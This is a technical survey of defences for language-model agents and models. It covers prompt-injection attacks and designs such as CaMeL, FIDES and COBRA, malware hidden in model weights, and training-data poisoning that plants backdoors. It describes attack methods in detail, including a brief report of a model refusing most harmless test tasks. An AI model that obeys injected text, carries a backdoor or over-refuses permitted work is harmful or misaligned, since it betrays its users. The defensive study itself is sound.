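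In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns developers not to rely on the comparison with SQL. It argues that the comparison leads people to expect a fix as complete as the placeholder, and that there may never be one. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but they can't fix a model that makes no firm distinction between instructions and data.

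The argument covers the model but not what the software around it can guarantee. David C recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit an agent's actions, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. In mid-2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit for software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

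### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Many developers have tried to make the model resist hostile text, or to detect such text before the model reads it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its maker's rules. Most designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against their defences, but they had usually tested them with fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

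The new attacks adapted to each defence. In one method, a language model proposes several hostile texts, the attacker tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the model then writes variations on the best ones. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Most of the 12 defences failed over 90% of the time. These are the results for the main defences against prompt injection in agents:

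| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Each uses a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
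| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

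The attackers had advantages that a stranger sending one e-mail would lack, including plenty of computing power and, when they attacked detectors, a confidence score after each attempt. But a stranger with a copy of the detector could get the same scores, as with file scanners. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. They did not test any design that limits what a deceived model can do, though several of them had helped create CaMeL, the best-known design of that kind.

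### Two models with different powers

In April 2023, Willison proposed the basis for CaMeL, an agent that would use two language models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads text from strangers. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them under names such as `$email-summary-1`. The planner can tell the software to show `$email-summary-1` to the user without seeing the summary itself.

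A hostile e-mail can now deceive only a model that has no tools, but it can still change the values that the planner uses. If the plan is to get Bob's address and send a document to it, a hostile sentence in the e-mail can supply the attacker's address instead. The planner will then send the document to the attacker, even though every step follows the plan.

### Six patterns for restricted agents

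*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) later described the two-model design as one of six designs. All six share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | Example | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A customer-service model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Text in the results can't affect the model |
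| Plan, then execute | An assistant decides to read today's calendar and e-mail it to the user's boss, then does exactly that | Change the body of the e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| Two models | A planner handles an address by name while a quarantined model extracts it | Change the address |
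| Code, then execute | A model writes a program for the whole task before reading any data | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | A car dealer's chatbot turns a question into a database search, then forgets the question before it replies | Influence the search, but not persuade the chatbot to offer a discount |

Only the last pattern mainly targets hostile text in the user's own message. A user may also include such text by accident, for example by pasting part of a web page into a request. Designs that trust the user's request would then treat the pasted instruction as the user's own.

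All six designs give up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current kinds of language model. They suggest building agents for narrower jobs, where a designer can list the actions in advance.

### How much a choice of eight labels can carry

In some of these designs, a more privileged model may see an answer from a model that has read hostile text, as long as the answer has a restricted form. Suppose a company's agent sorts incoming e-mail, and the quarantined model must answer with one of eight labels. The answer can carry at most

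log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

If a model can only answer from a list of eight options, its answer carries at most three bits, and an attacker can't fit a new instruction into that. Ordinary software has to enforce the list by rejecting any other answer, because a deceived model may ignore a request to keep to it.

Repeated answers can carry more information. After 1,000 e-mails the agent has received up to 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is enough for a few sentences if a later step turns the labels back into text. Even a field that accepts only e-mail addresses can carry an instruction, because an address can contain dozens of letters, so the planner shouldn't read it.

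Limiting the number of bits that reach the planner restricts what an attacker can tell it, but one label may be enough. If the labels include "refund approved" and the agent pays refunds automatically, the attacker only has to make the quarantined model choose that label. The company could instead have that label put the e-mail in a clerk's queue. In the invoice example, an attacker can get a hostile file sent to the accounts department, but they could have reached the same department with a real invoice.

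FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft, has an optional exception for answers from a small set, such as yes or no. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note that this exception was switched off in FIDES's own tests. They also object that someone checking a run can't tell whether an answer passed for a good reason or leaked a secret.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the two-model design with labels that follow every value. One of its authors is Christoph Kern, whose work on safe database queries appeared earlier. It has five main parts:

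- The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
- The quarantined model reads outside text when the program asks it to. It has no tools and returns values in a form that the program specifies.
- The interpreter runs the program and is the only part that can call tools.
- Labels record where each value came from and who may read it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, call these two records sources and readers. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
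- Policies are short functions, written in advance, that allow or refuse each tool call by looking at its arguments and their labels.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The planner might write this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
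address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's e-mail address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Without an attack, the interpreter goes through the program like this:

1. It fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted, because other people can edit them.
2. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns `budget.xlsx` and `bob@example.com`. Both values inherit the "untrusted" label.
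3. It fetches the budget. The user has already shared this file with Bob, so its label lists the user and Bob as permitted readers.
4. Before sending the e-mail, it runs the policy for `send_email`, which requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. Bob is one, so the e-mail goes out.

Suppose an attacker has added two sentences to the notes. The first is an instruction to forward the user's inbox to `mallory@example.com`. It has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards the inbox and the quarantined model can't add one. The second is a false statement that Bob has changed his address to `mallory@example.com`. The quarantined model may well return that address, and the program would then try to send the budget there. But Mallory isn't a permitted reader of the budget, so the policy blocks the email or requires the user's approval first. Willison's original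 design would have sent Mallory the document.

The attacker could also change the document's name in the notes. If the new name belongs to another file that Bob is allowed to read, the policy will let the agent send him that file instead.

*DAY14｜原來CaMeL沒被打穿？？* (jerry940917, 2026), a blogger's account of running the published code, describes how the code checks a tool call in stages. It always allows tools listed as having no side effects. For any other tool, it refuses the call if private data influenced the decision to make it. Otherwise, it applies the tool's own policy, and refuses the call if the tool has none. This last rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. The list of harmless tools needs care, because even fetching a web page can leak a secret to the site's owner through the page's address.

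CaMeL can also improve privacy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that the quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so a small model on the user's own computer might be enough. The company that runs the planner would then see the user's request but none of the e-mails or documents.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

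The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and 35 goals for attackers. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

Later tests found larger losses. Garby and colleagues, who built a competing system, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. Many banking tasks involve acting on what an untrusted file says, which the policies forbid. These results cover one part of AgentDojo and use different models, so they don't contradict the original figure, but they suggest that the loss depends heavily on the policies and the kind of work.

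The banking tests also show how much protection comes from planning first. There are 144 possible pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the task would never involve, so a program written before the agent sees the attack should have no step for it. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels and policies.

CaMeL also loses tasks because its planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, while CaMeL's planner needs a full description of that format beforehand. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added these descriptions and tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for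 the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners therefore seem to lose fewer tasks, though this is based on only two models.

### Secrets that escape the labels

A label protects a value only if the interpreter updates it correctly, which is harder than it sounds. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL based on an example from the 1970s. A program like this one reveals whether a customer is rich:

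```
small = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000000:
    small = False
if small:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "rich!")
```

If the balance is above a million, the program sets `small` to False and labels it secret, because the value depends on the balance. It then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` keeps its original public label. The last test therefore appears to depend only on public information, and the interpreter lets the e-mail go out. If the balance is lower, no e-mail arrives, and the stranger can infer the lower balance from its absence.

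An attacker can't simply insert this program, because the planner never reads the attacker's text. But the example shows that CaMeL's labels don't guarantee secrecy for every program a planner might write. Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter. When a policy stops a program, software that doesn't track labels can start another attempt. Whether an attempt was blocked may reveal one bit of a secret, and enough attempts could reveal all of it.

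LLMbda is a small programming language for agents that tracks labels through every operation. A computer-checked proof shows that secret data can't influence public results except through whether a program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the language model, so it applies to any agent written in LLMbda.

LLMbda also has an instruction, `endorse`, for treating an untrusted value as trusted when the user's task requires it. An agent that could use it completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attempted attacks. The planner must decide on each endorsement before it sees any untrusted data, but the proof does not rule out excessive endorsement.

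### Agents that give orders to other agents

Many companies use several agents, one of which takes the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies. They asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants through Slack, a messaging service. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider.

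The first two agents handled the instruction safely, as a value that their planners never saw. But the coordinating agent put the summary into a message that began "Send this summary to Julie" and sent it to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the hostile instruction and added a step that e-mailed the data to the outsider.

This is the same mistake as joining a visitor's text to a database command. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, works much like a placeholder. One agent sends another a message and a separate set of named values. The second agent's planner reads only the message, and the interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels, so policies still work in the second agent.

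In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attack tests for each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The added protection reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because the attacks did not adapt. Larger tests with adaptive attackers have also found weaknesses in every leading model. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

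### Agents that use a screen

Some agents operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. Their actions are hard to plan in advance because a page may not load, a button may not be where expected or a pop-up may cover it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each likely situation, such as "if a cookie banner is visible, close it". A quarantined model then identifies from the screen which situation applies.

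These programs average about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo. The agent performed at most 57% as well as leading models that could view the screen before every decision.

The branches also allow a new attack called branch steering. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The quarantined model identifies the ad as a banner, the program follows its cookie branch, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. The attacker has chosen among branches that the planner wrote, without adding any instructions to the program. Policies like the one for `send_email` are little help, because a click at a given point on the screen could open a preview or confirm a payment.

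In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that branch steering and related attacks succeeded in 87.8% of 74 tests against this agent, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary one. Their alternative, COBRA, checks the requests that the computer sends after each click. Before the agent looks at the screen, the planner lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. In the cookie example, a request to the attacker's site would fail because the cookie branch has no permission to visit it.

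COBRA blocked all the attacks in the researchers' own benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's ability to complete harmless tasks. On four benchmarks by other people, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. It gives much weaker protection on a site that has no approved description of its operations, because it can then restrict only which sites the agent contacts. It also can't tell whether what the screen shows is true. For example, a user might ask the agent to buy a certain camera if it costs less than $300. If an attacker can alter the displayed price, the agent may make a purchase that its rules permit but the user didn't want.

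### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies as the program runs, so a program may do an hour's work before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of every order in which the steps could happen, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. For example, a company's security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If any path reaches the disconnection without an approval step, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planner and requests a new program.

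CaMeLoT can enforce rules about the whole task that a check on a single tool call can't enforce, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. It simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. CaMeL's checks still have to run afterwards because some facts, such as the address in a stranger's e-mail, aren't known in advance.

Similar designs have begun to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES in the company's Agent Framework. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks policies before the agent acts. It hides untrusted results from its planner, which chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program at the start.

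Microsoft has also described prototypes for coding assistants. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, anyone can report a problem with a public project, so an attacker can write a report that tells the owner's assistant to copy information from a private project into a public comment. If that information stays labeled as private, a policy can block the assistant from posting it.

### False answers and tired users

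A quarantined model that reads a hostile e-mail can still write a false summary of it. The agent violates no policy by showing the summary only to the user, but the user may believe it and act on it. Labels could at least let the agent show which e-mail the summary came from.

Some attacks succeed because the user asked the agent to rely on data that an attacker controls. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker replaces the file with a false bill. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent were of this kind. One also succeeded against CaMeL, whose designers considered it outside what their system was meant to prevent. A human assistant with the same instructions might also pay the false bill, unless something about it looked wrong.

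A policy can require the user to approve unusual payments, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent e-mail while jet-lagged. Willison also doubts that ordinary users will want to write and maintain policies. Asking rarely and showing exactly what will happen probably helps. "Send budget.xlsx to mallory@example.com, which is not in your contacts" gives the user a better chance of spotting an attack than "Allow this action?"

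An agent can also reveal information through the pattern of its actions. Suppose a program downloads a picture from a public website once for each unpaid bill in the user's inbox. The requests contain no private data, but the website's owner can count them to learn how many bills are unpaid. An interpreter could block this by treating the number of repetitions as private, though it would then also block many harmless programs.

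### Tasks that need the data first

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan because the data determines the steps. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing program can't say which file to change until someone has read the error message. A planner can prepare for likely cases, but eventually it has to let the agent decide what to do after reading the data.

One AgentDojo task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests with the policies off, CaMeL's planner did this by writing a loop that took each instruction from the file and called whichever tool it named. The planner never saw the file, as intended, but anyone who could edit the file could use all the tools in the loop. Two attacks succeeded this way, although they were of a kind that planning first should have stopped.

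For such tasks, David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent that reads a stranger's e-mail and decides freely what to do next could draft a reply, but it couldn't open the user's other messages or send anything. An agent repairing the failing program could work on a copy of the code with no passwords or network connection, and the programmer would review its changes before using them.

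## Protecting against harmful weights and training data

The agent designs in the last section guard against hostile text that a model reads while it runs, but the model itself may already be harmful. A safetensors file uploaded to the model site could pass all of the loader's checks and still contain the bytes of a malicious program, hidden in the weights for other software to extract. Such a file could instead contain a backdoored model, which works normally until a user types the attacker's trigger.

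### Hiding a program in the weights

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its rough size, and 23 for its digits. The last few digits barely affect its value. In *Disarming Attacks Inside Neural Network Models*, Dubin (2023) gives the example of a weight of 0.0078125, which changes by at most 0.00000024 if someone overwrites its last eight bits. An attacker can therefore cut a program into pieces and store them in the last bits of many weights. At four bits per weight, ResNet101, a 170-megabyte image-recognition model, can hold about 20 megabytes of hidden data.

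In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) replaced whole weights with a standard first byte followed by three bytes of malware. The first byte sets the sign and most of the exponent, so each new weight's value stayed within a plausible range. After some retraining, a 178-megabyte model that recognised pictures of clothes could hold 36.9 megabytes of malware while losing less than 1% accuracy. They uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, and none of the 58 programs that scanned them found anything suspicious.

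Small models have less room to hide malware. When the same researchers put 3.4 megabytes of malware into Mobilenet, a 13.6-megabyte model, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 39.7%. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) measured how many low-order bits of every weight someone could overwrite before accuracy dropped by more than 1%. The limit was 24 of the 32 bits for AlexNet, the design used in the clothes experiment, and 18 for some others. Language models now commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which leaves less space per weight, but they have far more weights.

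A safetensors loader treats the hidden program's bytes only as numbers, so the program can't start itself. EvilModel needed a second program, already on the victim's computer, to read the weights in order, strip the first byte from each, join the rest and run the result. A malicious pickle or custom code in the model's repository could also extract and run the hidden program.

An attacker who already has a program running on the victim's computer could often download the malware directly. Hiding it in a model helps the attacker if the computer has no internet connection, or if a scanner would recognise the malware during a download. The program that extracts the malware may also look harmless, because it mostly rearranges arrays of numbers, as ordinary AI software does.

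The model site's main protection is therefore its existing practice of running no code from uploads. Cleaning the weights as well makes most sense for organisations that can't be sure every computer receiving the file is free of such a program.

### Rounding, noise and reordering

In *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) propose cleaning every model that enters a company, whether or not a scanner flags it. Their software rebuilds a pickle file from permitted parts and can save the result as safetensors. The design also includes a step that rewrites the weights to destroy anything hidden in them, but they rely on Dubin's earlier experiments for evidence that it works.

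Dubin hid 3.1 megabytes of ransomware in seven image-recognition models, then tried three ways of altering the weights to disable it. One replaced all 23 mantissa bits of each weight with random bits, one replaced at most ten low-order bits, and one rounded each weight to an eight-bit number. All three prevented anyone from extracting the ransomware. Randomising all 23 bits also ruined most of the models, but six of the seven kept almost exactly their original accuracy with the other two methods.

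The exception was VGG19, whose accuracy apparently fell from 74.2% to 70.1%. This drop may not be real, because the two figures may come from different test set-ups. The drop was practically the same whether Dubin changed one bit or ten, and the starting figure, unlike those for the other six models, matches the one in the EvilModel paper to three decimal places.

Dubin's payloads were fragile because a single wrong bit can ruin a program. A later hiding method, MaleficNet, spreads each bit of the hidden program over many weights and adds an error-correcting code, so the extracting program can repair a limited number of errors. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) found that random noise small enough to leave a model usable had practically no effect on MaleficNet's payloads. Noise strong enough to destroy the payloads also destroyed the models.

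They had more success with reordering. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x and calculates

3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x).

Suppose a network has two internal units that each apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The file stores their input weights as (2, −1) and their output weights as (3, 5). If a defender swaps the units, the file holds (−1, 2) and (5, 3), but the network adds up the same two terms, so x = 4 gives 24 either way. In matrix form, W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) gives the same result after the defender changes W₁ to PW₁ and W₂ to W₂Pᵀ, where P is a matrix that shuffles rows and Pᵀ undoes the shuffle.

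A layer with n units has n! possible orders, and the extracting program relies on one of them. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) explains that error correction can repair scattered damage but not a shuffle, which puts the wrong weight in nearly every position.

NeuPerm moved only about 60% of the weights in a small Llama language model. It didn't move the table that turns words into numbers, for example. An attacker could hide a program in the weights it doesn't move. Wood and Stringer tested this on TinyLlama, another small language model, in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026), and NeuPerm never removed a payload from that table. NeuPerm also failed in 23% of trials when MaleficNet's payload was in part of the model's attention layers. It shuffles those weights in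 only four large blocks, and 7 of the 24 possible orders leave at least two blocks in place.

Wood and Stringer's method shuffles the weights so that none keeps its original position. It removed the payload in every trial.

| Treatment | Effect on the hidden program | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random low-order bits per weight (Dubin) | Destroys simple payloads | ResNet101 stays at 75.84% accuracy |
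| All 23 digit bits random (Dubin) | Destroys simple payloads | ResNet101 falls from 75.84% to 4.35% |
| Rounding to eight bits (Dubin) | Destroys simple payloads | ResNet101 stays at 75.84% |
| Slight noise (Gilkarov and Dubin) | MaleficNet's payload survives | ResNet50 falls from 80.84% to 80.82% |
| Heavy noise (Gilkarov and Dubin) | Destroys MaleficNet's payload | ResNet50 falls from 80.84% to 0.09% |
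| Reordering some weights (Gilkarov and Dubin) | Destroys MaleficNet's payload, except where weights stay in place | ResNet50 stays at 80.84% |
| Reordering all weights (Wood and Stringer) | Destroyed every payload tested | Mistral 7B picks the same likeliest next token 98.75% of the time |

The last figure is below 100% because computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When Wood and Stringer ran TinyLlama with more precise arithmetic, the original and reordered versions agreed almost perfectly. At normal precision, reordering changed TinyLlama less than the mildest common form of compression did. The main practical drawback is having to adapt the tool to each new model architecture.

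### Messages in the order of the weights

Attackers can use reordering too, to hide data. Three different rows of a matrix can go in six orders, so their order can carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, which rounds down to two whole bits. In general, the order of n different rows can carry log₂ n! bits, rounded down. Wood and Stringer calculate that the order of 4,096 columns can carry 43,250 bits, and that all the layers of Mistral 7B together can carry about 714 kilobytes, enough for many kinds of malware.

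Their method, PermaNet, hides a message in the order of the model's rows without changing any of its numbers. To extract the message, a program sorts the rows into a standard order, for example by their values, and works out the message from how the file's order differs. Wood and Stringer hid an animated picture in Mistral 7B, saved the model as safetensors and recovered the picture perfectly. Shuffling the weights again removed the picture.

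If the standard order depends on a secret key, a defender who has neither the key nor the original model can't tell a message from an ordinary arrangement. Wood and Stringer therefore recommend shuffling every model from an untrusted source instead of looking for suspicious ones.

But an attacker might get around shuffling with a sorting step like PermaNet's. The attacker could hide a program in the low-order bits and have the extracting program sort the rows before reading them, so their order in the file wouldn't matter. Rounding would still destroy the hidden program, so a careful defender might both shuffle and round. An attacker could then look for bits that survive rounding.

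Whoever creates a model file chooses every number in it, and a treatment that keeps the model useful has to preserve most of the information in those numbers. The 100% success rates above apply to known hiding methods and don't guarantee safety for every possible file. Ensuring that loading a file never runs code from it is a protection that covers every file, and it makes a hidden program harmless on any computer without software to extract it.

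### Why no file check can find a backdoor

A backdoor takes effect whenever someone uses the model, so it doesn't need another program to extract it. Suppose a simple spam filter adds up a number for each word in an e-mail and blocks the message if the total is above 10. The word "prize" counts 4, and "heliotrope" counts −50. The filter's owner may have chosen −50 because they sell a product called Heliotrope and want customers' messages to get through, or a spammer may have chosen it so that messages containing the word reach their victims. The file is identical in both cases, so no check of the file alone can distinguish them.

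A rule against numbers as large as 50 would not help much, since the spammer could use five words that count −10 each. In a language model, each behaviour depends on many weights, which also contribute to useful behaviour. A format check can confirm that the weights are numbers of the right type and quantity, but it can't show how the model will respond to a particular sentence.

The treatments that remove hidden programs don't remove backdoors either. Reordering is designed to leave the model's answer to every input unchanged, including inputs with the trigger. Rounding might happen to weaken a backdoor, but a developer who chose it because it preserves the model's behaviour has little reason to expect that.

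Testing the model is also unreliable unless the tester can guess the trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 3,000 years.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Someone who trains a model can build a backdoor into it. An outsider may be able to add one to an honest developer's model by poisoning its training data, which means planting documents, for example on public websites, that teach the model the hidden behaviour. Earlier research usually assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison than small ones.

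Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For 36 of the models, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. These included the largest models, which trained on 260 billion tokens. The other 36 were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice the usual amount of text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data at random, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

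Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the model's output had visibly degraded.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, attacking that model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

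Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the researchers tested other behaviours. In one experiment, they continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned two finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

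These experiments do not show that 250 web pages are enough to take control of a leading AI system. Producing gibberish is simple, and a model may need more examples to learn a complicated behaviour, such as misusing an agent's tools in a particular situation. The largest model tested was small by late-2026 standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

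Still, the study suggests that the percentage of training data an attacker controls is the wrong measure of the danger. As developers collect more web text, an attacker has more places to plant documents but doesn't seem to need many more documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

Filtering training data helps, but like scanning uploaded files, it misses some attacks. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 25,000 will still get about 250 past it.

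### Splitting the data among models that vote

The nearest thing to a guarantee against poisoning comes from limiting how much of a system any one example can influence. Suppose the photo site wants a classifier to decide whether an uploaded picture shows a weapon, and trains it on pictures that visitors have labelled. It can follow the method that Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*:

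1. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any picture and its label into a number, assigns each training example to one of 230 groups.
2. The site trains a separate model on each group, using a procedure that always produces the same model from the same data.
3. All 230 models classify a new upload, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An example's group depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one never moves another to a different group. An attacker who adds or deletes one example can therefore change only one model, which has only one vote. Replacing an example is a deletion and an addition, so it may affect two votes.

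Suppose 170 models vote "weapon" and 60 vote "no weapon", and that the site's rule for ties favours "weapon". In the worst case, each example an attacker adds moves one vote from the leader to the other side. After r additions, the count is at worst

170 − r against 60 + r.

Suppose "weapon" leads the vote 170 to 60 and ties go to the leader. At worst, 55 added examples make the vote 115 to 115, so they can't change the answer, whatever they contain. With 56, the vote could be 114 to 116. More generally, a leader with a votes and a runner-up with b can withstand (a − b) / 2 additions, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the limit in this example is 54.

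This also covers backdoors. An attacker might add pictures of guns with a small yellow sticker and label them "no weapon", hoping that the models will later miss a real gun that has the sticker. If the attacker adds 55 such pictures, at most 55 models can learn from them. When the site checks a new picture with the sticker, it can work out the margin from the models' votes on that picture.

The site doesn't need to know whether its data already contains poison. If the models trained on that data vote 170 to 60, removing any 55 examples could not have changed the result either, so the answer is the same as it would have been without them. It may still be wrong, because the models can make mistakes even without poisoned data. Close votes give little protection; a vote of 116 to 114, for instance, can withstand only one addition.

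*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) notes that attackers may develop stronger, adaptive poisoning methods. The voting guarantee already covers these because its proof depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The guarantee also requires trusting the code that divides the data, trains the models and counts the votes.

### What the guarantee costs

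On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images. This guarantee requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and so more than 1,000 models. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each model gets fewer than 60, which is enough to learn to read digits fairly well but not enough for most tasks. On another set of images, the comparable figure was 20 additions or deletions.

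The guarantee can be stronger against an attacker who only changes labels. The pictures can then be grouped without using their labels, and every model can safely learn from all the pictures as long as it uses only its own group's labels. On the second set of images, this raised the guarantee from 20 changes to 176.

*Finite Aggregation* aims to get more from the same data by splitting it into smaller pieces and using each piece in several models' training sets. One poisoned example can then affect several votes, but the designers know which ones, so they can still calculate a limit on how many votes each example can affect. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) traces the guarantees of such methods to this limit.

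### Why voting suits classifiers better than language models

Votes among classifiers are easy to count because each classifier chooses from a short list of answers. Language models may answer a question equally well without sharing a sentence, so there may be no majority answer. The models could instead vote on each token, but there are often many reasonable next words, so the margins are narrow. A 500-token reply would need a safe margin at all 500 steps, because one changed word can alter everything after it.

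Language models also need far more data than models that read digits. If a developer divided the 260 billion tokens from Souly and colleagues' largest experiment among 230 models, each would get about 1.1 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with roughly 57 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the study's smallest model. The developer would also have to run all 230 models for every reply.

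The number of additions a vote can withstand is also small by the standards of the web. Protecting against 250 planted documents would require a lead of at least 500 votes, and an attacker who can publish 250 documents can probably publish 10,000. Other sites may copy a planted document with small changes, and each altered copy counts as another addition.

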